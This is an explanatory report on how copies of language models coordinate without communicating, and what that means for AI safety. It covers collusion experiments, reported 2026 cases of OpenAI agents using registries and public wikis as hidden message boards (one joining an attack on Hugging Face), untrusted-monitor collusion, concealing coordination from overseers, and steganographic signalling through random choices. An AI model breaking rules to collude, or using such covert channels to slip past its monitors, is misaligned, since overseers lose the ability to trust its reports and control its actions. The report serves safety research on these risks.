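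In the study by Hayler and colleagues, models from different developers agreed on a code more often in one game than in a nearly identical one. In both games, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can signal which by playing A or C. In the first game, both possible codes are worth 10 points, and a safe move is worth 8. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 points because nearly all of them used A for card 1 and C for card 2. In the second game, only the reverse code earns 10 points every time. Some programs chose it for the points, but others kept to alphabetical order, and the average fell to 6.48.

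The same conflict appeared when models had to choose the same lever. One lever paid slightly more than the others, and another had a big red arrow on it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-paying lever, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Either rule would have worked if both models had followed it.

Models agree most reliably when the cues lead to one answer, as with a number from 1 to 10 or a code that follows the alphabet. They agree less when two sensible rules give different answers, or when a prompt is as vague as "a rich man". Agreement between models and people also depends on the cue. Both can use distance on a board to coordinate, but when asked about prizes, people choose money and models choose chocolate.

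## What happens with many copies at once

In a group, a copy often needs to match only one of the others, and this gets easier as the group grows. Suppose a copy matches any one partner with probability m, and h partners choose independently. It misses all of them with probability (1 − m)^h, so it matches at least one with probability

1 − (1 − m)^h

With m = 0.1, that is 10% for one partner, 57% for eight and 99.9% for 64.

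The formula assumes that every copy has the same m, but a copy that picks a popular option is more likely to find a match than one that picks an unusual option. Suppose half the copies match any given partner 20% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 10%, but with 64 partners only about 50% of the copies find a match, because the other half never match however many partners they have.

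A larger group of copies is less likely to all choose the same option. Two copies of the example model from earlier, which answers 7 with probability 0.6, give the same answer 42% of the time, but eight copies all do so less than 2% of the time. A larger group is also less likely to all choose different options. Five copies choosing uniformly from ten numbers all pick different ones only 30% of the time.

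### A quiz with a shared wiki

*More than Independent* tests groups of 2 to 128 copies in a game where one match is enough. The copies take the same quiz of four questions, each about the share of workers in a US state who have construction jobs. The correct values are random numbers, so no model could have learned them in training. Half the copies have private notes with the answers to questions 1 and 3, and the other half have notes with the answers to questions 2 and 4.

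The copies can all write on a shared wiki, but it has no search and no list of pages. To read a page, a copy must type its exact title, including capital letters. A copy that lacks an answer can find it only by choosing the same title as a copy that posted it. The prompt forbids sharing answers or using anyone else's, and it doesn't mention that the other participants are copies of the same model.

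The researchers define the collusion rate as how often a copy that lacked an answer read the correct value in another copy's note and then gave it. Averaged over five models, this rate rose from 17% with 2 copies to 39% with 16 and 56% with 128. The last two columns of the table show, for groups of 16, how often copies with the answer posted it and how often the title one copy read matched the title another had posted under.

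| Model | Collusion rate, 2 copies | 16 copies | 128 copies | Posted the answer | Titles matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.5% | 73.2% | 93.2% | 62% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 58.4% | 86.5% | 89% | 27% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.0% | 38.4% | 45.8% | 95% | 34% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.5% | 22.0% | 42.2% | 42% | 18% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 3.1% | 12.7% | 3% | 17% |

The collusion rate depends on posting as well as matching, because a match has no effect if nobody posts. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B matched titles about equally often, but Qwen3-32B almost never posted its answers. Qwen3-4B matched and posted often, but its copies also posted many made-up numbers to the wiki, and other copies sometimes used those instead. Larger groups help by giving each copy more chances to match, but much of the difference between models comes from how they use the wiki.

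The most common titles were similar to the wording of the question. Qwen3-8B used the state's name followed by "construction occupation share" 51% of the time, and Gemma used "Construction Employment Share" 76% of the time.

More capable models did not collude more. The researchers ran 14 models in groups of 16 and ordered them by their accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. When the prompt included the rule against sharing, the collusion rate fell as accuracy rose, but this trend depended on four Claude models that hardly colluded. Without the rule, there was no clear trend. The researchers turned reasoning off or kept it low where they could, so the comparison doesn't show what these models would do after thinking at length about where to meet.

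The rule reduced collusion in many models but didn't prevent it. Removing the rule raised the collusion rate in eight of the 14 models, by 7 to 55 percentage points, lowered it in two and made no clear difference in four. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the most, from 0% with the rule to 55% without it. So its copies could find the same page, but they didn't share answers when the prompt forbade it. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 rarely used the wiki with or without the rule.

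The rule also affected where copies looked, although it isn't about titles. Removing it raised Qwen3-8B's title matches from 27% to 53% and lowered Gemma's from 58% to 48%. A match rate measured with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

### Predicting a group from pairs

The researchers used the behaviour of pairs to predict the collusion rate of larger groups. For each copy that lacked an answer, they estimated π, the probability that a single partner had posted the answer under the title the copy chose. With h partners holding the answer, the copy should find it with probability

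1 − (1 − π)^h

They calculated this separately for each copy and averaged the results, which accounts for the difference between popular and unusual titles. They also adjusted for made-up numbers and for how often copies used an answer they found.

The predictions were accurate for small groups. Across 50 groups of up to 16 copies, including groups that mixed two models, the typical error was about 1.3 percentage points and the largest was 9.3. Copies in groups of this size therefore behave much as they do in pairs, and their choices are close to independent.

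Larger groups usually colluded more than predicted. Gemma's predicted rate levels off at 79% because some copies chose titles that no partner in the pairs had posted under, but its measured rate was 89% with 64 copies and 93% with 128. Across the five models, the predictions for these two sizes were off by a median of 7 points.

Gemma's extra collusion came mainly from copies seeing what other copies had done. Some copies read a page in the first round but had no answer until the second. In groups of 64, these copies posted their answer 38% of the time if the page had 16 to 31 notes from other copies, and 68% of the time if it had 32 to 63.

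An experiment confirmed that the page caused the change. The researchers took a real page from a game with 64 copies and put it where a pair of Gemma copies would usually look. The share of these copies that posted rose from 20% to 63%, close to the 67% in the large group. The notes probably worked by making posting look normal. It is less likely that copies were returning a favour after finding an answer they needed, because notes with that answer raised posting only to 42%, compared with 65% for notes with the answer for some other state.

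Precedent affected Qwen3-8B differently. In pairs, 23% of the copies that might have looked for an answer in the second round stopped using the wiki and guessed, all of them after reading a page with no notes from others. With 128 copies, almost every page had notes from others, and only 1% stopped using the wiki. Accounting for this difference raised the predicted collusion rate from 75% to 86%, compared with a measured 87%. The researchers found this pattern after their prediction had failed, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment with Gemma.

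In both cases, the notes changed how readily copies used the wiki. Neither explanation involves copies agreeing on titles more often.

Telling copies that they shared the same weights had a similar effect. In groups of four, the researchers told Gemma either that "other instances of the same agent" were taking the quiz or that the others taking it were copies with the same weights. The second wording raised the collusion rate by 18 percentage points, but it made little difference in groups of 16 or more. It made the copies more willing to post notes. They already agreed on where to post them, since over 90% of first-round notes were on one title with either wording.

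### Why mixed groups match less

Two models with different favourite titles form a less effective group. Let p_t and q_t be the probabilities with which Qwen3-8B and Gemma choose title t, and let x be Gemma's share of the group. Two copies drawn at random are both Qwen with probability (1 − x)², both Gemma with probability x², and one of each with probability 2x(1 − x). Their titles therefore match with probability

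f(x) = (1 − x)² Σ p_t² + 2x(1 − x) Σ p_t q_t + x² Σ q_t²

If mixing made no difference, this would equal the average of the two models' own match rates, weighted by their shares:

w(x) = (1 − x) Σ p_t² + x Σ q_t²

To find the shortfall, subtract f(x) from w(x). The first term of w(x) has the factor 1 − x where f(x) has (1 − x)², and the difference between them is x(1 − x). The same happens with x and x². This leaves

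w(x) − f(x) = x(1 − x) [Σ p_t² + Σ q_t² − 2 Σ p_t q_t] = x(1 − x) Σ (p_t − q_t)²

A sum of squares can't be negative, so mixing models never raises the match rate above the weighted average. The match rate equals that average only if the group has just one model or the two models choose any given title equally often.

In the quiz, two Qwen copies matched with probability 0.30, two Gemma copies with probability 0.64, and one of each with probability 0.054. The squared differences sum to 0.30 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.054 = 0.832. In an evenly mixed group, the weighted average is 0.47 and the shortfall is a quarter of 0.832, or 0.208, so the predicted match rate is 0.47 − 0.208 = 0.262. The measured rates in three such groups were between 0.257 and 0.271.

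A mixed group can match less often than a group of either model alone. With 30% Gemma copies, the formula gives a match rate of about 0.23. The rate is 0.30 for Qwen alone and twice that for Gemma alone.

Collusion also fell, but by less in larger groups. In evenly mixed groups of 4, 8 and 16 copies, the rate was 15, 11 and 6 points below the weighted average. A copy needs only one match, and a larger group has more copies of its own model to match with.

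The two models' copies formed largely separate communities, and each model's collusion rate was about the same in a mixed group as it was alone. In a group with four copies of each model, Qwen's rate was 39.8%, compared with 36.9% for four Qwen copies alone. Gemma's rate was 49.8%, compared with 52.0% for four Gemma copies alone.

### When copies need to spread out

Some tasks require each copy to choose a different option, which identical copies with the same prompt can't do reliably. With N copies and K options, the probability that all their choices are different is at most

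(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

They reach this limit by choosing uniformly at random. With eight options, the limit is 87.5% for two copies but only 41% for four.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, gave two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table, without communicating. In one version, the copies took a target only if exactly one of them chose it. In another, both had to choose it in the same step. A third version mixed the two kinds of target.

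When the copies must divide the targets, they need at least four steps. If they always share one set of probabilities, their chance of avoiding a collision for four steps is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27%. They can finish more often than that because they have ten steps, which leaves room for some collisions.

The prompt gave each copy a different label, Leader or Follower. The researchers then compared several instructions for how the copies should reason, running 150 trials of each. The table shows how often the copies took all eight targets.

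| Instruction | Targets to divide | Targets to take together | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Choose the option that stands out | 47.3% | 42.0% | 50.0% |
| Predict the other copy and respond | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| Work out a division from the task and the labels | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

The labels alone were not enough, because a label like "Leader" doesn't specify which ball to take. In a test at temperature 0, the two copies never finished the dividing task, with or without labels. Both chose the same target, collided, changed their choice in the same way and collided again.

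Predicting the other copy's choice helped the copies divide targets but made them worse at taking targets together. The predictions were over 90% accurate when both copies had to choose the same target, but only about 30% accurate when they had to choose different ones, because both copies were reasoning in the same way.

The most successful instruction gave the copies a shared plan with different parts. Each copy first worked out whether a target needed one agent or both. If the targets had to be divided, it put them in a standard order and used its label to decide which to take, so the copies had different output distributions.

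This instruction supplied much of the solution, including the idea of using a standard order, so the result shows that copies can follow a method for dividing work, but not that they would invent one. When the task mixed both kinds of target, success fell from 99.3% to 18.0% without the step of judging what each target required.

### Private coin flips in a crowd

Randomness can help the copies spread out even if nobody has given them different roles. The minority game is a standard test of this. An odd number of players each choose side A or B. Those on the less crowded side gain one point, and the rest lose one.

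Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, analysed a game between a strong model and a weaker one. Suppose the weaker model's copies lean towards one side, choosing it with probability 1/2 + ε. The strong model's copies recognise this and choose the other side with probability q. They gain from this while they are rare, but once there are too many of them, their own side becomes the crowded one. In a large population, this happens when their share exceeds

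f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

Suppose the weaker copies choose A 60% of the time and the strong copies choose B 80% of the time, so ε is 0.1 and q is 0.8. The threshold is then 25%. If half the players are strong copies, 60% of all choices are B, and the strong copies lose more often than they win.

The strong copies can fix this by sometimes replacing their choice with a private coin flip. If each does so two-thirds of the time, it chooses B with probability 1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the two sides balance exactly. If they flip slightly more often, B becomes the smaller side again, and they win almost 60% of the time.

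The right amount of randomness depends on how common the strong copies are. Above the threshold, a strong copy must flip a coin with a probability greater than

r* = 1 − 2ε(1 − f) / [(2q − 1)f]

Here f is the strong copies' share of the population. In the example, r* rises from 22% when f is 30% to 67% when f is 50% and 96% when f is 90%. A fixed rate of coin flips only raises the share at which the strong copies start to lose.

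A small experiment with 11 players did not show the benefit. It used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the weaker one. In one condition, every player received a private random number each round, which it could use or ignore. The table shows Pro's average score per round minus Flash-Lite's, and the correlation between the choices of different Pro copies.

| Copies of Pro | Pro's advantage, no number | Advantage with a number | Correlation, no number | Correlation with a number |
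|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | −0.04 | – | – |
| 2 | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 3 | −0.04 | +0.03 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.24 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The random number made Pro's copies less alike in two of the three mixed groups that had more than one Pro copy, but it didn't give them a clear advantage. They seem to have made little use of it. Only 58% of their choices fitted the simplest rule (choose A when the number is below one half), compared with 50% by chance. Each result also comes from only one to three runs of 100 rounds, with the first 50 rounds discarded. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of what real coin flips would have achieved.

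The problem was clearest when all 11 players were Pro. Without random numbers, they lost an average of 0.40 points per round. Eleven players flipping fair coins would lose about 0.25, because the losing side is always larger. A group of only Flash-Lite copies lost 0.26, so Pro did worse than Flash-Lite despite being the stronger model.

### The message boards of 2026

Twice in 2026, large groups of OpenAI agents gathered in places where OpenAI did not intend them to communicate. The first case to become public began in July, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they shared a package registry (a service from which programs download software), and some used it as a message board.

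Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research investigated the case at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigators had to rely heavily on AI to analyse the records, and their data missed a small part of the activity.

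These agents could see traces of other agents in the registry, so they did not have to guess where others would go. One agent set up the main board, and more than 50 others joined it within a few hours. Another board had appeared about five hours earlier but received far fewer messages. METR doesn't explain why the later board received more.

The second case came to light in September, after agents taking a web research test had spent weeks using public wikis to help each other. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, by Von Arx, Byrd, Kitts and Larsen, revealed it, and Willison (2026) summarises that report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names on one German wiki, but the edit history that the researchers released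 contains 14,591 saved edits.

That history shows how agents behaved once they had arrived. Each agent answered a series of questions over an hour or two and kept no memory afterwards, so agents that were further along could leave answers for those behind them. Unlike the wiki in the quiz experiment, this one listed recent edits. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) found that agents mostly edited pages that others had just edited. When an agent added to an existing page for the first time, that page appeared among the latest 100 edits 89% of the time. A page with a fifth of those edits had about a one in five chance of being chosen.

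The agents' names followed the same pattern. If two in ten recent names contained "Scout", about two in ten new ones did too. Shared habits alone would not easily explain this, because the popular words changed from day to day. "Watcher" was common on 17 June and "Scout" on 20 June.

But agents can also look alike without copying. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) used the wiki's log of page requests to examine newcomers whose first page did not yet contain the group's shared markers. Of those who later used a marker, 40% had requested another page that contained one, compared with 32% of those who did not go on to use one. Lütje first took this as evidence that the markers spread from agent to agent, but later withdrew that conclusion, because agents that behave alike may visit the same pages and write the same things anyway.

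The wiki's page names may have been a real Schelling point. Several naming schemes that agents proposed failed within hours, but one built from details in every agent's task instructions caught on, and an agent could work out such a name without having seen it. However, Lütje lists three other explanations that the data can't rule out: the agents may have had the same habits, tried to please an imagined evaluator, or thought of themselves as a team. It is also unclear whether working together helped them, because groups that coordinated more did not reliably get further in the test, as far as the wiki's records show.

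Nobody outside OpenAI knows how so many agents came to use this wiki. The public records don't include the agents' instructions for the test. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had not publicly explained how or why its agents used other people's websites as message boards. One agent may have found the wiki and left traces that led others there, or many may have found it separately because they searched in the same way.

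Agents probably met on other sites besides the German wiki. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites by 10 September, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most sites had only a handful of posts, and many of the finds were unconfirmed. If they are genuine, agents tried many places but gathered in large numbers at only a few.

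## What shared choices mean for one model monitoring another

An untrusted monitor is a model that checks another model's work even though it might have bad aims. A developer might use one because the developer's fully trusted models are too weak to find subtle faults in a stronger model's work. The monitor may even be a copy of the model it checks, which makes the habits that lead copies to choose alike a safety concern.

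The worry is that the two copies could cooperate without ever exchanging a plan, so that the monitor knowingly approves harmful work. This argument has four premises:

1. Both copies find the same option obvious, so they settle on it without communicating.
2. Both copies want to collude.
3. The option is specific enough to mean something to the monitor, yet the overseer (the person or trusted program supervising both copies) misses it.
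4. The copies still agree when they are doing real work.

The argument depends on all four premises. The evidence for shared choices is strong, at least in simple games, but much weaker for the other three.

### Finding the same option obvious

Two copies trying to match agreed 72% of the time in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, but both copies had the same prompt. A worker and its monitor have different prompts, because one does a task and the other judges the result. The formula for agreement, Σ pq, applies to one model under two prompts as well as to two models. In the earlier example, swapping the probabilities of 3 and 7 cut agreement from 42% to 26%, and giving two copies different prompts could lower their agreement in the same way.

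*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* notes that the theory guarantees a unique focal point only under strong assumptions, including that both players find the same things salient. Copies of one model are more likely than different models to meet that condition, but sharing weights doesn't ensure it.

The 72% figure also describes a single choice. If collusion depended on three independent choices, and copies matched on each with probability 0.72, all three would match with probability

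0.72³ ≈ 0.37

With five choices, the copies would match on all of them 19% of the time, and with ten, 4% of the time. With three choices, they would have to match on each one about 96.5% of the time to match on all of them 90% of the time.

The rate at which the copies match on all three choices depends heavily on whether the choices are independent. It would stay at 72% if copies that matched on the first choice always matched on the other two, and fall to 16% if they never failed to match on more than one choice. Real choices probably lie between these extremes, since one shared idea can determine several details.

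The games also don't penalise a mismatch. A model that fails to match gets no reward, whereas a monitor that doesn't recognise what its copy intended may report the work. A success rate that looks impressive in a game could therefore be too low for a model trying to avoid discovery.

### Why private randomness doesn't help

Two isolated copies can't improve their chance of agreeing by making private random choices. As shown earlier, the agreement rate can't exceed the probability of the monitor's most likely option, whatever the other copy does. The other copy can reach that limit without any randomness, by always choosing that option. This assumes that neither copy can see the other's random draws, since a random value that both could see would be shared information.

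The same reasoning limits what a model gains from being able to act at very low rates, as some frontier models can. If two copies each act independently on one task in 1,000, the chance that both act on a given task is one in a million. Rare actions may be hard for an overseer to catch, but when each copy chooses them at random, the other copy can't predict which tasks it will choose.

### Wanting to collude

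Models that can coordinate won't necessarily do so. In the wiki quiz in *More than Independent*, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 could find each other's pages but never colluded when a rule forbade it. The rule banned both sharing answers and using other copies' answers, and it was the ban on sharing that stopped them.

Other models colluded despite the rule, which shows that some copies will break an instruction when it helps them with a task. But copying quiz answers doesn't show that they would want harmful work to pass inspection. The experiment gave the copies an ordinary reason to cheat and didn't test whether they had lasting aims of their own.

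A monitor can also be too lenient without colluding. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 models on tasks such as judging whether code was correct or an action was risky. Each model judged the same work placed at different points in a conversation. In the baseline, a user presented the work in a new conversation. In the other versions, the work appeared as something the model had just produced, either earlier in the same reply or in its previous turn.

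The models often judged the same work more favourably when it appeared as their own. On a set of real programming problems, this made their ratings less reliable at separating working code from faulty code. Reliability was measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working solution gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. It fell from 0.99 in the baseline version to 0.92 when the model rated code from its previous turn, and to 0.89 when it rated code within the same reply.

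In another test, the models had followed malicious instructions planted in the code they were editing. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve the resulting code when it was presented as the model's own work. More reasoning didn't consistently reduce this bias.

Telling a model that the same model had written the work did not by itself produce the bias. This is mildly reassuring about a separate copy that reads the work in a new conversation, because it suggests that the models had no general tendency to favor copies of themselves. It is weaker evidence about a model with bad aims, since Khullar and colleagues weren't testing such models and think the bias is unlikely to have the same causes as deliberate collusion.

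This bias also makes collusion harder to identify. If a monitor approves its copy's faulty work, the cause may be a decision to help, a blind spot that both copies share, or this bias, and the approval alone isn't enough to tell which. Because the bias was strongest when models judged work they had just generated, a test that uses a fixed set of examples from elsewhere can make a monitor look more reliable than it will be in use.

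### Meaning something without being noticed

Strong shared habits help copies of a model agree, but they also make each choice less informative. If a model answers 7 in 97% of calls, a copy that sees another 7 can infer almost nothing about why the model chose it, because an honest copy would usually choose 7 too.

Suppose one piece of work in 100 is harmful, and every harmful piece contains a feature that a monitor could recognise. If 10% of harmless work also contains that feature, only about 9% of the pieces with it are harmful. If only one harmless piece in 1,000 contains it, the share rises to 91%. But a feature that rare is also easier for an overseer to notice, especially if the overseer compares many pieces of work.

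*For Your Eyes Only* uses a game to test how well models manage both halves of this problem. One copy of a model describes two words, and a second, isolated copy has to work out which word was the target. In another version, the researchers told the first copy to avoid anything a typical reader could identify as coordination. A small model then screened the descriptions and rejected those that gave the answer away. Each pair of words was played twice, with each word as the target once, and the table shows how often the second copy was right both times. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

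| Model | No need for concealment | Told to conceal | Told to conceal, rejected descriptions count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 65% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 54% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80% | 39% | 37% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 97% | 39% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 24% | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69% | 9% | 5% |

Concealment sharply reduced success in six of the seven models but hardly affected Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an overseer can't assume that every model will fail when it has to conceal. Some of the low scores may also understate what the models can do. DeepSeek V4 Pro often kept reconsidering its approach until it reached the answer length limit, which counted as a failure, and it might have done better with a longer limit.

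The screening was much weaker than a serious overseer's would be. The small model acted as a casual reader, flagging only obvious markers without searching for hidden ones or comparing descriptions across trials. The 92% is therefore the rate at which coordination gets past a casual reader, and a determined one might catch far more.

Coordination was also weaker between models from different developers. The researchers chose 30 pairs of words on which three models had all succeeded with their own copies, then tested the models with each other. Success under concealment fell from 100% (guaranteed by how the words were chosen) to between 40% and 83%, depending on which model wrote and which read. On these figures, using a monitor from a different developer would reduce the risk, but most pairings of different models still did much better than chance.

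### From games to real work

In that word game, the researchers told both copies that they were playing, and told the second one to find a target. A monitor in real use would be given an ordinary task, with nothing to suggest that it might contain a message. The researchers saw no successful coordination when they tried the game without warning the second copy, but they didn't test this systematically. They also caution against treating their results as evidence about real tasks such as writing code or summarising documents.

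The frontier agents that Hayler and colleagues tested often failed to coordinate, even in very simple games. Newer models later did far better, but they had a clearly stated game to prepare for, which a monitor would not have.

*Schelling Coordination in LLMs*, a literature review from a fellowship at the research organisation Apart, reports that models coordinated far less often in deployment-like tests, which are closer to the monitoring case, than in simple games. However, the most realistic test had no baseline for accidental matches. The models discussed, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old as of late 2026. Newer models may show the same gap between games and realistic work, but the older models' success rates are a poor estimate of theirs.

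### What an overseer can learn by sampling

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can learn its default choices by collecting its answers and counting them, so copies of the model have no secret access to those choices. The more reliably two copies agree, the easier their choice is to discover.

If two copies agree with probability A, each must have a favourite option with a probability of at least A, because of the limit on agreement described above. The chance that an overseer fails to see that favourite in N independent calls is therefore at most

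(1 − A)^N

If copies of a model agree on a choice 72% of the time, five calls would fail to produce their most common answer at most 0.2% of the time. If they agree only 10% of the time, 44 calls would reduce the chance of missing it to about 1%.

This works only if the overseer samples under the same conditions as the copies. The copies may be responding to a long conversation or a set of files that the overseer hasn't reproduced. The overseer may also not know what the copies are trying to achieve, which can change the option they favour. For example, an overseer that had only asked models to pick a number would expect 7 or 42, and would miss the switch to 1 when they try to match each other.

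A developer with complete records can replay the original context, which removes much of the first difficulty. Guessing the aim is harder. A model might also recognise the replay as a test and answer differently. These points for and against the overseer come from reasoning, not experiments, and they don't show how often an overseer would succeed.

### Isolated tests or realistic ones

Researchers disagree about how much we can learn from simple coordination games. *Schelling Coordination in LLMs* argues that the ability to coordinate matters for safety only when models can use it for strategic aims under realistic conditions. On this view, a model that matches a copy of itself on heads or tails poses little danger unless it can also plan, understand its situation and apply the skill to a real task. If so, researchers should test these abilities together, and coordination may not be worth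 studying alone.

*More than Independent* argues for starting with pairs, which it calls "a cheap baseline" for the risk of collusion. The researchers predicted the behaviour of small groups they had already run. They also forecast the results of 22 mixed groups in advance, and the method held in 20. Its failure in larger groups led them to the effect of precedent.

Pair tests can still miss rare behaviour. Copies of Qwen3-32B never colluded in pairs but sometimes did in larger groups. The pairs had posted too few answers for a precise estimate of the risk. If a test finds no successes in 400 independent attempts, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.75%, which would matter to a developer who runs a monitor millions of times.

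Realistic tests have the opposite weakness. When copies of a model fail to collude in one, it's unclear whether they chose different options, weren't inclined to collude or couldn't conceal their collusion. If they failed only because they couldn't find a shared option, a new model that coordinates modestly better could be much riskier, but the same improvement might change nothing if they weren't inclined to collude.

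The simple games and the realistic tests therefore measure different things. The games are worth keeping because they help explain the results of the realistic tests, but a high score in a game shouldn't be used to estimate how often a monitor will fail.

### What to measure

An evaluator should measure how often the worker and the monitor make the same choice when given the prompts they will receive in use, including the surrounding files and conversation. The evaluator should also measure agreement between copies that have no reason to match, to show how much agreement occurs without any attempt to coordinate.

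The evaluator should also test monitors that run on a different model from the one they monitor, since different models usually make the same choice less often than copies do. Pairs of different models vary widely, though, and the same two models may share more defaults under one prompt than under another. A developer needs the match rate for the particular pair it plans to use. It also needs to know how well each monitor finds faults, because a monitor that never colludes is of little use if it misses most of the harmful work.

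These measurements need repeating because developers update models, sometimes without announcing it, and an update to either model can change which options the two share. Copies that work in a common space also see what earlier copies did there, so the agreement rate on the first day may not hold after thousands of copies have worked there.

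## What random-looking output can carry as a hidden signal

Two copies of a model can choose the same option without communicating. But if one copy has information the other lacks, such as which of two files contains a fault, it has to send a message to share it. Steganography means hiding such a message in output that looks ordinary. Random choices suit this well because no answer is wrong and an odd answer needs no explanation.

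### The prisoners' problem

Cryptographers often explain steganography with the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons published in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages only if he can read them, so they have to hide the plan in messages that look innocent.

In the original version, the warden also hopes to fool the prisoners with forged messages, so each message contains extra bits that prove who sent it. Simmons explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that the prisoners can use some of these bits for their plan. If l of a message's r proof bits carry hidden information, only r − l bits still protect against forgery. A free choice, such as a random number, can carry hidden information without weakening this protection.

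### When a hidden message is secure

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, a paper first presented in 1998, treats the warden's task as a statistical test. The warden sees an output and must decide whether it is ordinary or carries a message. He knows the probabilities of both kinds of output, and everything about the method except a secret key that the prisoners share. The security of the method depends on the relative entropy between the two distributions, also called the KL divergence:

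D = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

Here P_C(x) is the probability of output x when the sender is not hiding a message, and P_S(x) is its probability when the sender is. If the two distributions are identical, D is zero and the warden can only guess. Otherwise, a warden who never accuses an innocent sender misses a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−D), which is 93% for D = 0.1.

The earlier example model answers 7 in 60% of calls and otherwise gives only 3, 4 or 8. Suppose it used all ten numbers equally often when sending a message. D would be 1.75, so the warden would miss at least 30% of single-answer messages. He would actually miss 40%, because he could be certain of a message only when he saw one of the six numbers the model normally never gives. After three answers, he would miss only 6%.

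The baseline for detecting a hidden signal is the model's usual behaviour, not a uniform distribution. A model that answers 7 far too often fails a test of randomness, but that isn't a sign of a hidden message. It would be more suspicious if a model with a strong favourite suddenly began choosing evenly.

Cachin also warns that a method can be secure in theory but useless in practice. A well-encrypted message looks just like random bits, so it is perfectly hidden wherever random bits are ordinary, but no warden who reads prisoners' messages would let them exchange random bits. But a user who asks a model for a random password expects random-looking characters, so a password could carry such a message without looking unusual.

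### How much fits into a free choice

When a question has several equally good answers, a sender can hide a message by choosing the answer that stands for it. This doesn't work if only one answer is right, because changing it would be a visible mistake. Cachin gives the example of a digital picture with many versions that look the same to the eye. If there were 1,024 such versions and the sender normally picked one at random, the choice of version could carry 10 bits.

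A perfectly hidden message can contain, on average, at most as many bits as the entropy of the ordinary output. The receiver learns the message from the output, which can't convey more bits than its own entropy. Hiding the message perfectly requires leaving the output's distribution unchanged, so its entropy is unchanged too.

A uniform choice from 1 to 100 has an entropy of log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. For a skewed choice, the entropy is 6.64 minus the relative entropy between that choice and a uniform one. One model described earlier chose 42 in 78% of calls. If it divided the other 22% equally among the remaining 99 numbers, its entropy would be

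−0.78 log₂ 0.78 − 0.22 log₂ (0.22/99) ≈ 2.22 bits

The assumption that all the other numbers are equally likely gives the highest entropy possible for a model that chooses 42 this often. The table compares this with other cases. A 20-bit message can single out one of about a million possibilities.

| Choice from 1 to 100 | Entropy (bits) | Choices needed for 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 6.64 | about 3 |
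| 42 in 78% of calls, the rest spread over 99 numbers | 2.22 | about 9 |
| 42 in 78% of calls, the rest spread over 5 numbers | 1.27 | about 16 |
| Always 42 | 0 | impossible |

The strong favourites that make models poor random number generators therefore also leave less room for a hidden message, including in passwords. Going by Irregular's estimate of their entropy, one of Claude's 16-character passwords could hold a perfectly hidden message of at most about 27 bits. Raising the temperature would usually allow a longer message.

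Supplying a random number from outside can prevent a model from hiding a signal in its choices. If the model follows a fixed rule to turn that number into an answer, it has no choice left to make, and an overseer who knows the number can check the result.

A low limit on the size of a hidden signal is only partly reassuring, because a single bit can be enough to signal to a monitor whether to approve a piece of work. Longer answers also contain many free choices of wording, and the entropy of those choices adds up.

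### A code that both sides know

The receiver also has to know what each output means. Language models make it practical to send hidden messages that no reader can detect. But every method for sending them needs something that only the two sides share, such as a key, a convention or an instruction, according to *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026).

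Unlike prisoners, who could agree on a code before their arrest, isolated copies of a model would have to arrive at the same code separately, which makes the code itself a Schelling point. This is a much larger coordination problem than choosing a number, because n signals can be paired with n meanings in n! ways, and each pairing works if both sides use it. Ten signals allow more than 3.6 million codes. Even with two signals, which allow only two codes, programs written by different models usually failed to agree on what the light meant in the game with the cat and the dog. *More than Independent* notes that agreement on one exact hidden code has been weaker than agreement on simple picks.

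A code that copies of a model find through shared habits is also less secret than a key, because an overseer with access to the same model could look for the code in the same way.

The word game in *For Your Eyes Only* tests whether isolated copies can convey one bit, namely which of two words is the target. The researchers used 300 pairs of words, split equally among near-synonyms, abstract words and concrete words. The type of word made little difference for most models.

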